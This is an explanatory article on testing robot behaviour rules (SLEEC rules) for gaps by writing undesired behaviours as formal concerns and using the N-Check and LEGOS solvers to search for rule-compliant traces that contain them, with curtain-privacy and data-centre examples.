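# Testing a robot's behaviour rules for gaps by searching for undesired behaviour they still allow

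## Behaviour rules, traces and what makes a rule set insufficient

A robot that helps people dress, brings them ingredients or watches for falls can have behaviour rules on top of its technical specification. These rules cover things like privacy, consent and when to call for help. They are meant to keep the robot from doing anything objectionable, but they can have gaps that still allow it. To test for such a gap, a tester writes the undesired behaviour in a formal language and has a program search for a sequence of events that contains it and still obeys every rule.

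*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of a dressing robot that exposes a patient by dressing them in a room with the curtains open. One rule requires the robot to start within 10 minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. Without this exception, a robot that starts after five minutes with the curtains open complies with the rule. An engineer who compared the robot's log with the rule would find no violation, even though the robot had exposed the patient.

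### Where the rules come from

Rules of this kind are called SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. The approach started at the University of York, where Townsend, Paterson and colleagues developed a process for turning principles like dignity or autonomy into rules concrete enough for one particular robot (*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, 2022). The process is to choose the principles, link each to something the robot can do and write a preliminary rule, look for concerns, find and resolve conflicts, and then refine the rule, usually by adding exceptions. In adult care, for instance, dignity leads to instructions as varied as addressing people by their preferred title, keeping sensitive information confidential, and letting them make their own tea if they like to. Townsend and colleagues want the people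 who design the robot to have empathy, but do not expect to build it into the machine.

The process produces rules in English. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) uses one of them, for a nursing home, as its worked example. The robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. If the user is undressed, it leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

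Rules written in English are hard to check by machine, so *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) introduced a small formal language for them and a way to test pairs of rules for conflict and redundancy. N-Check, published by Feng and colleagues in 2024, keeps the language but analyses the whole rule set at once and adds a test for gaps. The tool LEGOS-SLEEC implements N-Check.

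*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) recommends that ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users all help write the rules. The groups in the N-Check study were much smaller. For each of nine systems, one or two technical people worked with one to four non-technical people. The participants were all co-authors of the paper: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They wrote 233 rules, ranging from 15 for a forest-protection system to 39 for a home-care robot. The dressing robot had 31 rules with a total of 39 exceptions, which is more than most people could keep in mind while working out what the rules together still allow.

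### The rule language

A SLEEC rule has the form "when trigger then response" and is written in terms of events and measures. An *event*, such as OpenCurtain, happens at an instant. A *measure*, such as underDressed, is a value that the robot can read at any time. Event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase one. Measures can be true-or-false values, numbers, or steps on a scale (light, moderate or strong wind). Some come straight from a sensor, while others are estimates, as when the robot infers a user's distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice.

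The trigger is an event, optionally with a condition on measures. The response is an event that must happen, or one that must not. Yaman and colleagues illustrate the rest of the language with a firefighting drone that films a building, and one of their rules reads:

```
when CameraStart and personNearby
then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
otherwise GoHome
```

If the camera starts while somebody is near, the drone must sound an alarm within two seconds. The word "within" sets the deadline, and "otherwise" introduces the fallback, which is to fly home if the drone misses the deadline, perhaps because its loudspeaker is broken. A prohibition looks much the same, with "not" in front of the event, but it always needs a time limit because without one a single trigger would disable the event permanently. For example, another rule forbids the drone from flying home for five minutes after it sounds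 the alarm.

"Unless" introduces a *defeater*, a clause that cancels the response or puts another in its place when some condition on the measures holds. Defeaters can follow one another, and the last one whose condition holds wins:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
unless personNearby then GoHome
unless temperature > 35
```

The drone sounds its alarm unless somebody is near, in which case it goes home, because a loud alarm next to a person (probably a firefighter) is antisocial. Above 35 degrees the rule requires nothing, because there is likely to be a fire, which outweighs the worry about filming bystanders.

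This last case, an "unless" with no response after it, is easy to misread. Troquard and colleagues illustrate this with "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Most readers conclude that if Ana is in Rome, she stays away. But a speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may still join remotely from Rome. The phrasing suggests the readers' conclusion (philosophers of language call this a conversational implicature), but the sentence's meaning doesn't include it. Following the logician Quine, Troquard and colleagues read "φ unless ψ" as meaning only ¬ψ → φ. Likewise, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" requires the robot to open them when the user is dressed, but doesn't specify what it should do otherwise. If the curtains are to stay shut when the user is undressed, the rule has to include that too, as the nursing-home rule does.

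Feng and colleagues use the curtain rule "when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed". Before any analysis, N-Check rewrites rules into an equivalent form without "unless", so this one becomes "when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes". If the user is underdressed when the request comes, the rule does not apply, and the robot may leave the curtains closed or open them immediately. On the strict reading, an exception written to protect privacy only removes the duty to open the curtains and does not forbid opening them.

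### Traces and deadlines

Whether a robot has kept a rule depends on what happened and when. N-Check represents this as a *trace*, a finite sequence of states

$$\sigma = (E_1, M_1, \delta_1), (E_2, M_2, \delta_2), \dots, (E_n, M_n, \delta_n)$$

Here $E_i$ is the set of events that occur at state $i$, $M_i$ assigns a value to every measure at that state, and $\delta_i$ is the state's time. Times strictly increase from one state to the next, but the gaps can be any size, so a half hour in which nothing happens does not need an entry for every minute.

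Suppose a rule's trigger occurs at state $i$ and the response is "$e$ within $t$". The trace fulfils the response if some state $j \geq i$ has

$$e \in E_j \quad \text{and} \quad \delta_i \leq \delta_j \leq \delta_i + t$$

Both ends of the window count. If the time reaches $\delta_i + t$ and $e$ has still not occurred, the trace violates the response at that moment. For "not $e$ within $t$" the window is the same, but $e$ must occur nowhere in it, and the first occurrence is the violation. Where there is an "otherwise", a missed deadline is not yet a breach: the fallback starts its own clock at that moment, and the trace fulfils the response as a whole if it fulfils the fallback from there. A trace fulfils a rule if it fulfils the response every time the trigger occurs with its condition true. (If the trigger never occurs, it fulfils the rule trivially.)

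N-Check evaluates the trigger's condition only when the trigger occurs. If a user is dressed when asking for the curtains to be opened but undressed ten minutes later, an "unless underDressed" exception in the curtain rule does not apply, and the robot must still open them.

A response with no "within" has different meanings in the two published versions of the language. In N-Check, the missing limit is zero, so the response has to come at the same instant as the trigger. Yaman and colleagues take it to mean that there is no deadline, so they count a rule that just requires an alarm as weaker than one that requires it within two seconds. It seems safest to write the limit out.

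The following rule does so. It is constructed for illustration in the style of the published dressing-robot rules, and is in effect the curtain rule with its exception removed:

```
R1: when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

Here are two traces for it, with one measure, underDressed.

| Trace | Time (minutes) | Events | underDressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | OpenCurtainRequest | false |
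| A | 12 | OpenCurtain | false |
| B | 0 | OpenCurtainRequest | false |
| B | 30 | none | false |
| B | 45 | OpenCurtain | false |

Trace A fulfils R1 because the curtain opens 12 minutes after the request. Trace B violates R1 at minute 30, and opening the curtain at minute 45 does not undo the violation. A trace that stops right after the request does not fulfil R1 either, because no state in it has the curtain opening in time, even though the robot has done nothing wrong yet. Feng and colleagues define a weaker notion for such unfinished traces, which requires only that no violation occurs up to a given state.

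### What the rules allow, and when that is too much

Feng and colleagues write $L(\text{Rules})$ for the set of all traces that fulfil every rule in a rule set. These traces are the allowed behaviour, meaning everything a robot could do without breaking a rule, in any circumstances the language can describe. With no rules, $L(\text{Rules})$ contains every trace. Adding a rule either removes some traces or leaves the set unchanged.

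The robot may therefore do whatever no rule forbids. R1, for example, requires the robot to open the curtain after a request but does not apply until a request occurs, so a robot that opens the curtain unasked at three in the morning is within the rules.

Yaman and colleagues' version is slightly less permissive. Once a rule's trigger has occurred, the rule blocks the other events in its own vocabulary until the required response has happened. In their example, a drone has a nearly empty battery and a person is close by. One rule requires GoHome and the other requires SoundAlarm. Both events appear in both rules, so each rule blocks what the other requires, and the rules conflict. Under N-Check's definitions, the drone can do both at once, and that trace fulfils both rules. The more permissive reading applies to the test for gaps because that test is part of N-Check.

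The test also needs a *concern*, which is an undesired behaviour in formal wording, so that a solver can look for it. Write $L(c)$ for the set of all traces that contain the concern $c$. Then Rules is *insufficient* for $c$ if and only if

$$L(\text{Rules}) \cap L(c) \neq \emptyset$$

that is, if at least one trace breaks no rule and contains the concern. For R1 such a trace is easy to make by hand. Take trace A and change underDressed to true in both states. R1 still holds, because underDressed does not appear in it. If the concern is that the robot opens the curtain in front of an underdressed user, the altered trace lies in both sets, and R1 alone is insufficient to prevent it.

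A single trace is enough to make a rule set insufficient, however unlikely that trace is, because the definition does not involve probability. A rule set is insufficient only relative to a concern that somebody has written down. The definition also applies only to the rules, not to any particular robot's software. Even if the dressing robot's software never opened a curtain on an underdressed person, the rule set would still be insufficient, because another robot built to the same rules might do so.

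Feng and colleagues define four other faults in the same terms, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the tool that checks for all of them. A rule is in vacuous conflict if its trigger occurs in no allowed trace. This happens, for example, when one rule requires opening the curtain within 30 minutes of a request and another forbids opening it for 40 minutes. A situational conflict is a situation that the robot can reach without breaking any rule but cannot continue from without breaking one. A rule is redundant if removing it allows no new behaviour. A rule set is over-restrictive if some behaviour that the robot should be able to perform occurs in no allowed trace.

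## Writing the undesired behaviour as a concern

A concern starts in ordinary words, such as "the robot might expose someone who is undressing". Somebody then has to decide which events, conditions and time limits describe it. The solver searches for exactly what they wrote, so a mistake in that description can make the result wrong.

### Facts

N-Check has a separate construct for this, the *fact*, which comes in two forms:

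```
exists e and p while response
exists e and p while not response
```

Here *e* is an event, *p* is a condition on the measures, and the response takes the same form as in a rule. A trace σ satisfies the first form if it has some state *i* with

$$e \in E_i, \qquad M_i \models p, \qquad \sigma \models_i \text{response}$$

The last part means that the trace fulfils the response, counting time from state *i*. For the second form, the trace must fail to fulfil the response. A fact without a condition leaves out "and p", and a fact about only the event and its condition leaves out the "while" part.

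A rule must hold in every state where its trigger occurs, while a fact must hold in at least one such state, so its trigger has to occur. A trace in which nothing happens all day therefore fulfils every rule, because no trigger occurs, but satisfies no fact. This is why a concern can't be written as a rule. A solver searching for a trace that fulfils "when UndressingStarted then OpenCurtain within 20 minutes" could return a day on which nobody undresses.

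The concern for the curtain example, constructed for illustration like R1, is:

```
C1: exists UndressingStarted while OpenCurtain within 20 minutes
```

In C1, the user starts undressing and the curtain opens within the next 20 minutes. The limit is a guess at how long somebody stays undressed. It makes C1 usable for a robot that can't sense clothing, but it is crude. C1 covers a harmless trace in which the user is dressed again after five minutes and the curtain opens at minute 15, and it misses a curtain that was already open when the undressing started.

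### Four patterns

Many worries fit one of the patterns below. The concerns are constructed, with event and measure names from Feng and colleagues' examples.

| Pattern | Worry | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | The robot leaves a user who has just fallen | `exists UserFallen while LeaveUser within 30 minutes` |
| Required act left out | Nobody calls for help after a fall | `exists UserFallen while not SupportCalled within 24 hours` |
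| Act done too late | Help takes too long to be called | `exists UserFallen while not SupportCalled within 10 minutes` |
| Act done in the wrong condition | The robot dresses somebody with the curtains open | `exists DressingStarted and curtainsOpen` |

The concerns about a missing call and a late call differ only in their time limit. The language has no word for "never", so the writer has to pick a time after which a call would be no use. Omitting the limit doesn't express "never", because N-Check treats a missing limit as zero. "exists UserFallen while not SupportCalled" therefore describes a fall with no call at that instant, which is true of almost any fall, including one followed by a call a minute later.

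The ten-minute version also covers a call that never comes. To find only late calls, a tester might add a second fact, "exists UserFallen while SupportCalled within 60 minutes". N-Check accepts a set of facts as one concern and requires a trace to satisfy all of them, but not in the same state. If the user falls twice, a trace can satisfy one fact with a fall that nobody responds to and the other with a fall that gets a prompt call. For most purposes the simpler concern is good enough, since leaving a user on the floor for ten minutes is undesired whether the call comes late or never.

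The syntax does not distinguish facts about undesired behaviour from facts about desired behaviour. Feng and colleagues use facts for both, and one of their desired behaviours is that the robot should stay with a user for at least 30 minutes after a fall. (Calinescu and colleagues use "facts" only for desired functions and call undesired behaviours "concerns".) In Feng and colleagues' example, one rule requires a call for support within 10 minutes of the fall, and another requires the robot to leave within 15 minutes of the call. No allowed trace has the robot staying for 30 minutes, so the rules are over-restrictive. Deleting the rule about leaving fixes this, but the remaining rule is still insufficient for the forbidden-act concern in the table, because it allows the robot either to stay or to leave. A tester who wants to check both whether the robot *can* stay and whether it *might* leave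 needs a separate fact for each.

### Turning a rule into a concern

There is a mechanical way to get a concern if somebody can state the rule they wish the robot had. A trace breaks the rule "when e and p then response" if and only if the event occurs at least once, with the condition true, and the trace does not fulfil the response from there. In symbols, the negation turns "every" into "some":

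$$\neg\,\forall i\,\big(e \in E_i \wedge M_i \models p \Rightarrow \sigma \models_i \text{response}\big) \iff \exists i\,\big(e \in E_i \wedge M_i \models p \wedge \sigma \not\models_i \text{response}\big)$$

The right-hand side is the fact "exists e and p while not response". For the curtain rule with the exception "unless underDressed", this gives "exists OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed while not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes", meaning that a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened and the robot does not open them within 30 minutes. If the response is a prohibition, the two negations cancel, so negating "when UndressingStarted then not OpenCurtain within 20 minutes" gives C1.

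N-Check uses this construction to find redundant rules. It removes a rule from the set, negates it, and checks whether the remaining rules are sufficient for the result. If they are, the rule was redundant. A tester looking for gaps has to negate a rule from outside the set, because no allowed trace breaks a rule already in it. That rule could be one the group dropped from an earlier draft or one written for a similar robot.

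A rule with an "unless" clause can produce more than one concern. Calinescu and colleagues discuss a rule that requires a home-care robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding somebody on the floor. Its "unless" clause forbids the call during those four minutes if the person doesn't assent.

Rewriting it without "unless" gives one rule for users who assent to the call and another for users who don't, and each has its own negation:

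```
exists HumanOnFloor and humanAssents
while not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

exists HumanOnFloor and not humanAssents
while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

The concern about users who assent is that the robot fails to call for help, and the concern about users who don't is that it calls against their wishes. The second concern negates the original rule and so repeats a mistake in it. Calinescu and colleagues point out that an unconscious person cannot assent to anything, so calling an ambulance for somebody unconscious counts as undesired behaviour under this concern, although it is what everybody would want. Adding the condition userResponsive, as they do in their corrected rule, would fix the concern as well.

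### How a concern goes wrong

The N-Check paper itself contains a miswritten concern. To illustrate insufficiency, Feng and colleagues take the curtain rule with its exception and test it against what they describe as a privacy concern. In their table of examples it reads:

```
f1: exists OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
```

As printed, f1 describes a dressed user asking for the curtains to be opened, which threatens nobody's privacy. The same "not" appears both in the table and in the sample of the tool's output, which gives a trace in which underDressed is false. A later example reuses f1 as a *desirable* behaviour and correctly shows that the curtain rule permits it.

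No sensible change to the rules could prevent f1, because f1 is the situation that triggers the curtain rule. A rule set that excluded it would leave the curtain rule in vacuous conflict. A rule set is insufficient for a concern if some allowed trace satisfies the fact, and over-restrictive for a purpose if no allowed trace does. If the same fact is used as both a concern and a purpose, the tool will therefore always report one of these problems.

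The concern they had in mind was presumably something like this:

```
exists OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed
while OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

The paper states the concern backwards, but the example's conclusion still holds. The curtain rule is insufficient for this version too, because it doesn't apply to an underdressed user. The definitions are unaffected.

The repaired version still isn't quite right because, as with a rule's trigger, the condition is checked only at the moment of the event after "exists", which here is the request. If the user is underdressed when asking but puts on a dressing gown before the curtain opens 25 minutes later, the trace satisfies the concern even though nobody has been exposed. The concern also misses the case where the user is dressed when asking but undressed when the curtain opens. "exists OpenCurtain and underDressed" is shorter and checks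 the condition at the moment of the harm, but it needs a robot that can measure underDressed.

Names also cause trouble because the solver treats them as symbols with no meaning. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) discusses a hospital triage robot whose rules mention both MeetingUser and MeetingPatient. Patients are the robot's only users, so the two events are the same, but the logic treats them as unrelated. A rule about MeetingUser would not block a concern about MeetingPatient, so the tool would report a gap that isn't there.

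C1 has this weakness because nothing in the logic connects UndressingStarted with underDressed. A rule that keeps the curtain shut for underdressed users therefore does not rule out a trace in which somebody starts undressing and underDressed stays false throughout. The same paper extends the language with statements that supply such links. One form of these statements would allow "when UndressingStarted then underDressed until DressingFinished", which makes underDressed true between the two events.

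The group would catch most of these mistakes by writing two short traces that everybody agrees on, one bad and one fine, before running the tool, and checking by hand that the concern covers only the bad one. For f1, a trace of a dressed user asking for daylight would have been enough to reveal the mistake.

### Where concerns come from

**Stakeholder workshops.** The people who write the rules are the obvious first source of concerns, and Townsend and colleagues' process already asks them to look for some. In the nine case studies, N-Check found 44 concerns that the rules did not prevent. Participants kept 38 and rejected six as too general to be real gaps. The number kept ranged from one each for the home-care and dressing robots to nine for a system that makes self-driving cars aware of emergency vehicles. Feng and colleagues don't report how many concerns the groups wrote in total, so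 the figures don't show how often the rules already prevented a concern.

The 2024 language-model paper also describes a small experiment with two pairs of people, a philosopher with a psychologist and a lawyer with a doctor. Each pair wrote rules for one system without automated checks and for another with them. The systems were a phone app for patients with chronic lung disease and a robot for people with dementia. With the checks, it took three rounds to remove every insufficiency from the app's rules and one round for the robot's. The participants said that testing for gaps and over-restriction made them more confident that they had written enough rules, and those who had worked without it wished they had used it. Feng and colleagues don't count the concerns here either. The participants were also co-authors, so their favourable views are somewhat weaker evidence.

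**Legal duties.** A law or a regulator's standard is usually too abstract to negate directly. The same paper turns a duty to ensure the privacy and autonomy of people using care services into a rule that is easy to negate, which is that the robot opens the curtains on request but leaves them closed if the user is undressed. For their home-care robot, Calinescu and colleagues list the EU's AI Act and its data-protection law, the GDPR, as binding sources, along with standards and guidance from bodies such as the UK's Care Quality Commission.

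Sometimes the duty needs an event that the robot doesn't have yet. For example, privacy law might lead stakeholders to add RemoveData to the triage robot, and they can't write a concern about data the robot fails to delete until they do. The closest thing to a count for this source comes from the N-Check case study of a system that checks data-processing agreements against the GDPR. The system's 26 rules left four concerns open, and the participants considered all four relevant.

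**Hazard analysis and incident reports.** Safety engineers routinely list the ways a machine could hurt somebody, and a hazard described as an event in some condition is already close to a fact. An incident report is even closer, since it records what happened and when, but it can be difficult to decide how much of that detail to keep. If the curtain opened 12 minutes after a resident began to undress, a concern with "within 12 minutes" would miss the same incident at minute 13, whereas a two-hour limit would mostly find cases where the resident had long since dressed. The N-Check case studies don't report how many of their concerns began as hazards or incidents, although a safety analyst took part.

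Obstacle analysis comes from goal-oriented requirements engineering, an approach associated with Axel van Lamsweerde. Engineers start from what a system is supposed to achieve and break it down into requirements. In obstacle analysis, they negate a goal and work backwards to the conditions that could make the negation true. Dalal Alrajeh and colleagues later automated part of this with model checking and machine learning. An obstacle could make a good concern because it describes how a goal could fail as well as the failure itself.

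Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, also connect goal models to SLEEC rules, but they use obstacles differently. In their method, an obstacle is an event that should stop a task, and it becomes a rule of the form "when ObstacleEvent then not PursuingTask". For example, in their medical sensor network, a patient's switch to partial monitoring is an obstacle to tracking vital signs outdoors. Negating that rule would give a useful concern, that the network keeps tracking a patient who has withdrawn consent for it. Silva Junior and colleagues instead check the rules for conflicts, and find one between this rule and another that requires outdoor tracking within 300 seconds of its start.

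**Language models.** A language model could plausibly draft a long list of concerns from a description of the robot, but the published SLEEC tools use models for other jobs. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses one to help people understand and debug the rules they have written. In the 2024 paper, the model proposes links between names, such as the one between MeetingUser and MeetingPatient. It proposed 103 links across the nine case studies, and the ethicist, lawyer, philosopher and psychologist who reviewed them accepted 53. Sorting the links took 4 to 30 minutes per system. The model tended to propose links where there were none, and its confidence scores were of little use.

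A similar success rate would be more acceptable for concerns than for links. A false link removes traces from the search and can hide a real gap, so somebody has to check every link. A bad concern doesn't change the allowed behaviour, and the group spends only a few minutes on a trace that turns out not to matter. That seems worthwhile for a few harms that nobody in the group had thought of, but these studies give no count of how many a model would find.

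## Searching for a trace that obeys every rule and contains the concern

An event can happen at any whole-numbered time and any number of times, so there are infinitely many traces and no program can check them all one by one. N-Check instead combines the rules and the concern into a single logical formula. A solver then works out whether the formula can be true. If it can, the solution describes a trace that obeys the rules and contains the concern.

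### Removing "unless"

SLEEC rules can have exceptions to exceptions, and fallbacks with exceptions of their own. Before translating the rules, Feng and colleagues flatten them with a function, here called N, that takes a response and the condition p under which it applies:

$$\begin{aligned}
N(e \text{ within } t,\; p) &= \{\,p \Rightarrow e \text{ within } t\,\}\\
N(r_1 \text{ unless } q,\; p) &= N(r_1,\; p \wedge \neg q)\\
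N(r_1 \text{ unless } q \text{ then } r_2,\; p) &= N(r_1,\; p \wedge \neg q)\,\cup\, N(r_2,\; p \wedge q)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line works the same way for a prohibition. In a chain of exceptions the last "unless" is the outermost, so N deals with it first. The drone rule from earlier, in which the drone sounds an alarm, or goes home if somebody is near, or does neither above 35 degrees, becomes two rules:

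```
when CameraStart and not (temperature > 35) and not personNearby
then SoundAlarm

when CameraStart and not (temperature > 35) and personNearby
then GoHome
```

Neither applies above 35 degrees, which is how the flat form expresses an exception with no response after it.

N can't remove "otherwise" in this way, because whether the fallback applies depends on what the robot has done by the deadline, and no condition at the moment of the trigger can express that. It keeps the "otherwise" and flattens the fallback separately. Take this constructed rule:

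```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
otherwise (TellUser within 5 minutes
           unless userAsleep then CallCarer within 5 minutes)
```

The rule becomes two rules with the same 30-minute deadline. One falls back on TellUser if the user is awake, and the other on CallCarer if the user is asleep. The condition userAsleep is evaluated at minute 30, when the robot misses the deadline, rather than when the user makes the request. So if a user asks for daylight and falls asleep at minute 20, the robot calls the carer instead of waking the user to say that the curtain is stuck.

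Feng and colleagues show that a flattened rule is longer than the original by at most a constant factor. But a chain of exceptions produces several flattened rules, and each repeats the conditions of the exceptions that come after it, so their total length can grow with the square of the chain's length. This growth matters little for rules that people write by hand.

### From rules to formulas

The translation produces formulas in FOL*, a version of first-order logic in which the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) range over objects that belong to named classes. Every object has numerical attributes, such as a time, and a true-or-false attribute that determines whether the object exists in a given solution. Formulas can compare numerical attributes, add them and multiply them by constants, using only whole numbers.

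| In the rule language | In FOL* |
|---|---|
| An event, such as OpenCurtain | A class with one object for each occurrence, which has a time |
| The measures at one moment | One object of a class M, with a time and an attribute for each measure |
| A rule | A "for all" formula |
| A concern | A "there exists" formula |

An object of class M works like a snapshot of everything the robot can read at one moment. The response "e within t", timed from a snapshot m, becomes

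$$\exists x{:}e\;\big(m.time \leq x.time \leq m.time + t\big)$$

and "not e within t" is the negation of this. Write p(m) for the condition p evaluated on snapshot m, and R(m) for the response timed from m. The rule "when e and p then R" becomes

$$\forall o{:}e\;\exists m{:}M\;\big(m.time = o.time \,\wedge\, (p(m) \Rightarrow R(m))\big)$$

and the concern "exists e and p while R" becomes

$$\exists o{:}e\;\exists m{:}M\;\big(m.time = o.time \,\wedge\, p(m) \,\wedge\, R(m)\big)$$

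An "otherwise" becomes an "or". Either the trace fulfils the main response, or the main response has failed by its deadline, the trace has a snapshot at exactly that deadline, and the trace fulfils the fallback from that snapshot onward.

The rule formula requires a snapshot of the measures whenever the trigger occurs. Without this requirement, a solution could omit the measures then, and rules with conditions on them would never apply.

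The translation also needs an axiom that one moment has only one set of measure values:

$$A:\quad \forall m_1, m_2{:}M\;\big(m_1.time = m_2.time \Rightarrow m_1 \equiv m_2\big)$$

Suppose, for example, that a rule forbids opening the curtain for 30 minutes after a request from an underdressed user, and the concern is that the robot opens it within that time. The rule prevents the concern. Without the axiom, a solution could have two snapshots at the moment of the request, one with underDressed true and the other with underDressed false. The first would satisfy the concern's "there exists". The second would satisfy the rule's, because the rule requires nothing when the user is dressed, and the solver would report a gap that doesn't exist.

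Write T for the translation and c for the concern. Feng and colleagues prove that

$$L(\text{Rules}) \cap L(c) \neq \emptyset \iff T(\text{Rules}) \wedge T(c) \wedge A \text{ is satisfiable}$$

The left-hand side is the definition of insufficiency, so the rules have a gap exactly when the formula has a solution. The proof turns a trace into a solution by creating one object for every event in every state, with that state's time, and one snapshot for every state. To turn a solution back into a trace, it collects the objects that exist, groups them by time and puts the groups in order.

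N-Check runs three of its other tests by changing the fact in this formula. To test a rule for vacuous conflict, for example, it uses the fact that the rule's trigger occurs. If the formula has no solution, no allowed trace triggers the rule. Situational conflicts need a separate encoding because they require a situation from which *every* continuation fails. This encoding finds some of these conflicts but not all.

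### How the solver searches

The theorem guarantees that the translation neither adds nor loses gaps. N-Check then solves the resulting formula with LEGOS, a solver that Feng, Marsso and colleagues built to compare system requirements with laws and described in *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2023).

One of their examples is also a search for a gap. An Ontario law says that nobody should access personal health information that is inaccurate or out of date. A data centre has three requirements that are meant to ensure this:

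- Nobody may access data until 15 days after its collection.
- Nobody may update a value until a week after its collection or last update.
- Nobody may access a value unless somebody collected or updated it within the past week.

LEGOS finds a sequence of events that meets all three requirements and still breaks the law. The limits on updating don't apply to collecting the same data again, so the centre can collect a new value and keep supplying the old one. A fourth requirement, which forbids collecting data twice, closes the gap.

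LEGOS uses Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether a formula mixing logic and arithmetic has a solution. SMT solvers are reliable on such formulas when they contain no quantifiers, so LEGOS has to remove the quantifiers first. The simplest way is to fix the number of objects at n, then replace each "for all" with an "and" over the n objects and each "there exists" with an "or". Times can stay as unknowns, however large they are. But if quantifiers are nested k levels deep, the resulting formula grows roughly as $n^k$, and if it has no solution, a solution with n + 1 objects might still exist.

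LEGOS therefore starts with no objects and adds them as needed. It keeps a *domain*, the set of objects it has added so far, and in each round it gives Z3 two versions of the problem.

In the *over-approximating* query, each "there exists" creates a new object, but each "for all" applies only to objects already in the domain. The new objects are exempt from the rules, so the query is looser than the original problem. If the query has no solution, the original problem has none either.

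The *under-approximating* query also requires every new object to be identical to one in the domain, so nothing is exempt. It is too strict, because the solution may need an object that LEGOS hasn't added yet, but any solution to it is genuine.

LEGOS also starts with no rules, and adds a rule only when a candidate solution breaks it. For a rule set and a concern, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Build both queries from the concern and the rules added so far, using the current domain.
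2. Solve the over-approximating query. If it has no solution, stop and report that the concern is impossible under the rules.
3. Solve the under-approximating query. If it has no solution, the domain is too small. Find the smallest solution to the over-approximating query. If it contains more objects than the user's bound allows, stop and report that the search has exceeded the bound. Otherwise add its objects to the domain and go back to step 1.
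4. If the under-approximating query has a solution, check it against the full rule set. If it obeys every rule, stop and return it. If not, add a rule that it breaks and go back to step 1.

Feng and colleagues work through this by hand, using only the second and third of the data centre's requirements, and reach a solution in the seventh round with five objects in the domain. Adding rules late keeps the formulas short. For example, LEGOS might never add the rules about falls when searching for a curtain opening at the wrong time.

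The possible outcomes are these:

| Outcome | What it means for the rules and the concern |
|---|---|
| Solution | An allowed trace contains the concern, so the rules are insufficient |
| UNSAT | No allowed trace of any length contains the concern |
| Bounded-UNSAT | No allowed trace within the bound contains the concern, but a larger one might |

The bound limits the number of objects but not the span of time. Two events forty years apart need no more objects than two events a minute apart. This suits legal and social rules, where deadlines range from seconds to years.

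### The curtain example

R1 requires the robot to open the curtain within 30 minutes of a request, and C1 is the concern that the curtain opens within 20 minutes after the user starts undressing. Neither refers to a measure, so the snapshots would only repeat the times of the events, and the formulas are easier to read without them. Let q stand for a request, u for the start of undressing and c for an opening of the curtain:

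$$\begin{aligned}
T(R1) &= \forall q\,\exists c\;\big(q.time \leq c.time \leq q.time + 30\big)\\
T(C1) &= \exists u\,\exists c\;\big(u.time \leq c.time \leq u.time + 20\big)
\end{aligned}$$

**R1 alone.** In the first round there are no rules and the domain is empty. C1 requires an undressing $u_1$ and an opening $c_1$ no more than 20 minutes later. The over-approximating query has a solution, but the under-approximating query doesn't, because the domain contains nothing that $u_1$ or $c_1$ could equal. LEGOS adds both to the domain.

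In the second round, the under-approximating query has a solution too. Z3 may choose any times that fit, such as

$$u_1.time = 0, \qquad c_1.time = 0$$

LEGOS then checks this candidate against R1. The candidate contains no request, so R1 requires nothing and is satisfied. The search ends with a one-state trace in which the user starts undressing and the curtain opens, both at time 0.

R1 is therefore insufficient for C1. The trace is somewhat artificial because the two events happen at the same instant, but an opening at any time up to minute 20 would also satisfy the formula, which has no condition favouring a more realistic time.

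**Adding R2.** The obvious repair is a prohibition:

```
R2: when UndressingStarted then not OpenCurtain within 20 minutes
```

As a formula, this is

$$T(R2) = \forall u\,\forall c\;\neg\big(u.time \leq c.time \leq u.time + 20\big)$$

The first two rounds go as before, but now the candidate breaks R2, so LEGOS adds R2 to the query. In the third round, both $u_1$ and $c_1$ are in the domain, so R2 applies to them. C1 requires $c_1$ to fall within the 20 minutes, but R2 requires it to fall outside them, so the over-approximating query has no solution and LEGOS reports UNSAT.

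The whole refutation fits in a few lines:

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∃u ∃c (u.time ≤ c.time ≤ u.time + 20) | C1 |
| 2 | ∀u ∀c ¬(u.time ≤ c.time ≤ u.time + 20) | R2 |
| 3 | u₁.time ≤ c₁.time ≤ u₁.time + 20 | Step 1, with the names u₁ and c₁ for the events that exist |
| 4 | ¬(u₁.time ≤ c₁.time ≤ u₁.time + 20) | Step 2, applied to u₁ and c₁ |
| 5 | Contradiction | Steps 3 and 4 |

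The names u₁ and c₁ stand for any undressing and any opening, at any times, so the five-line refutation rules out infinitely many traces. The refutation does not use R1, so any rule set that contains R2 excludes C1.

The contradiction depends on the two time limits. If the concern allowed 25 minutes instead of 20, step 3 would permit openings up to minute 25, while step 4 would still exclude only those up to minute 20. The solver would then find a trace, such as one in which the curtain opens at minute 21.

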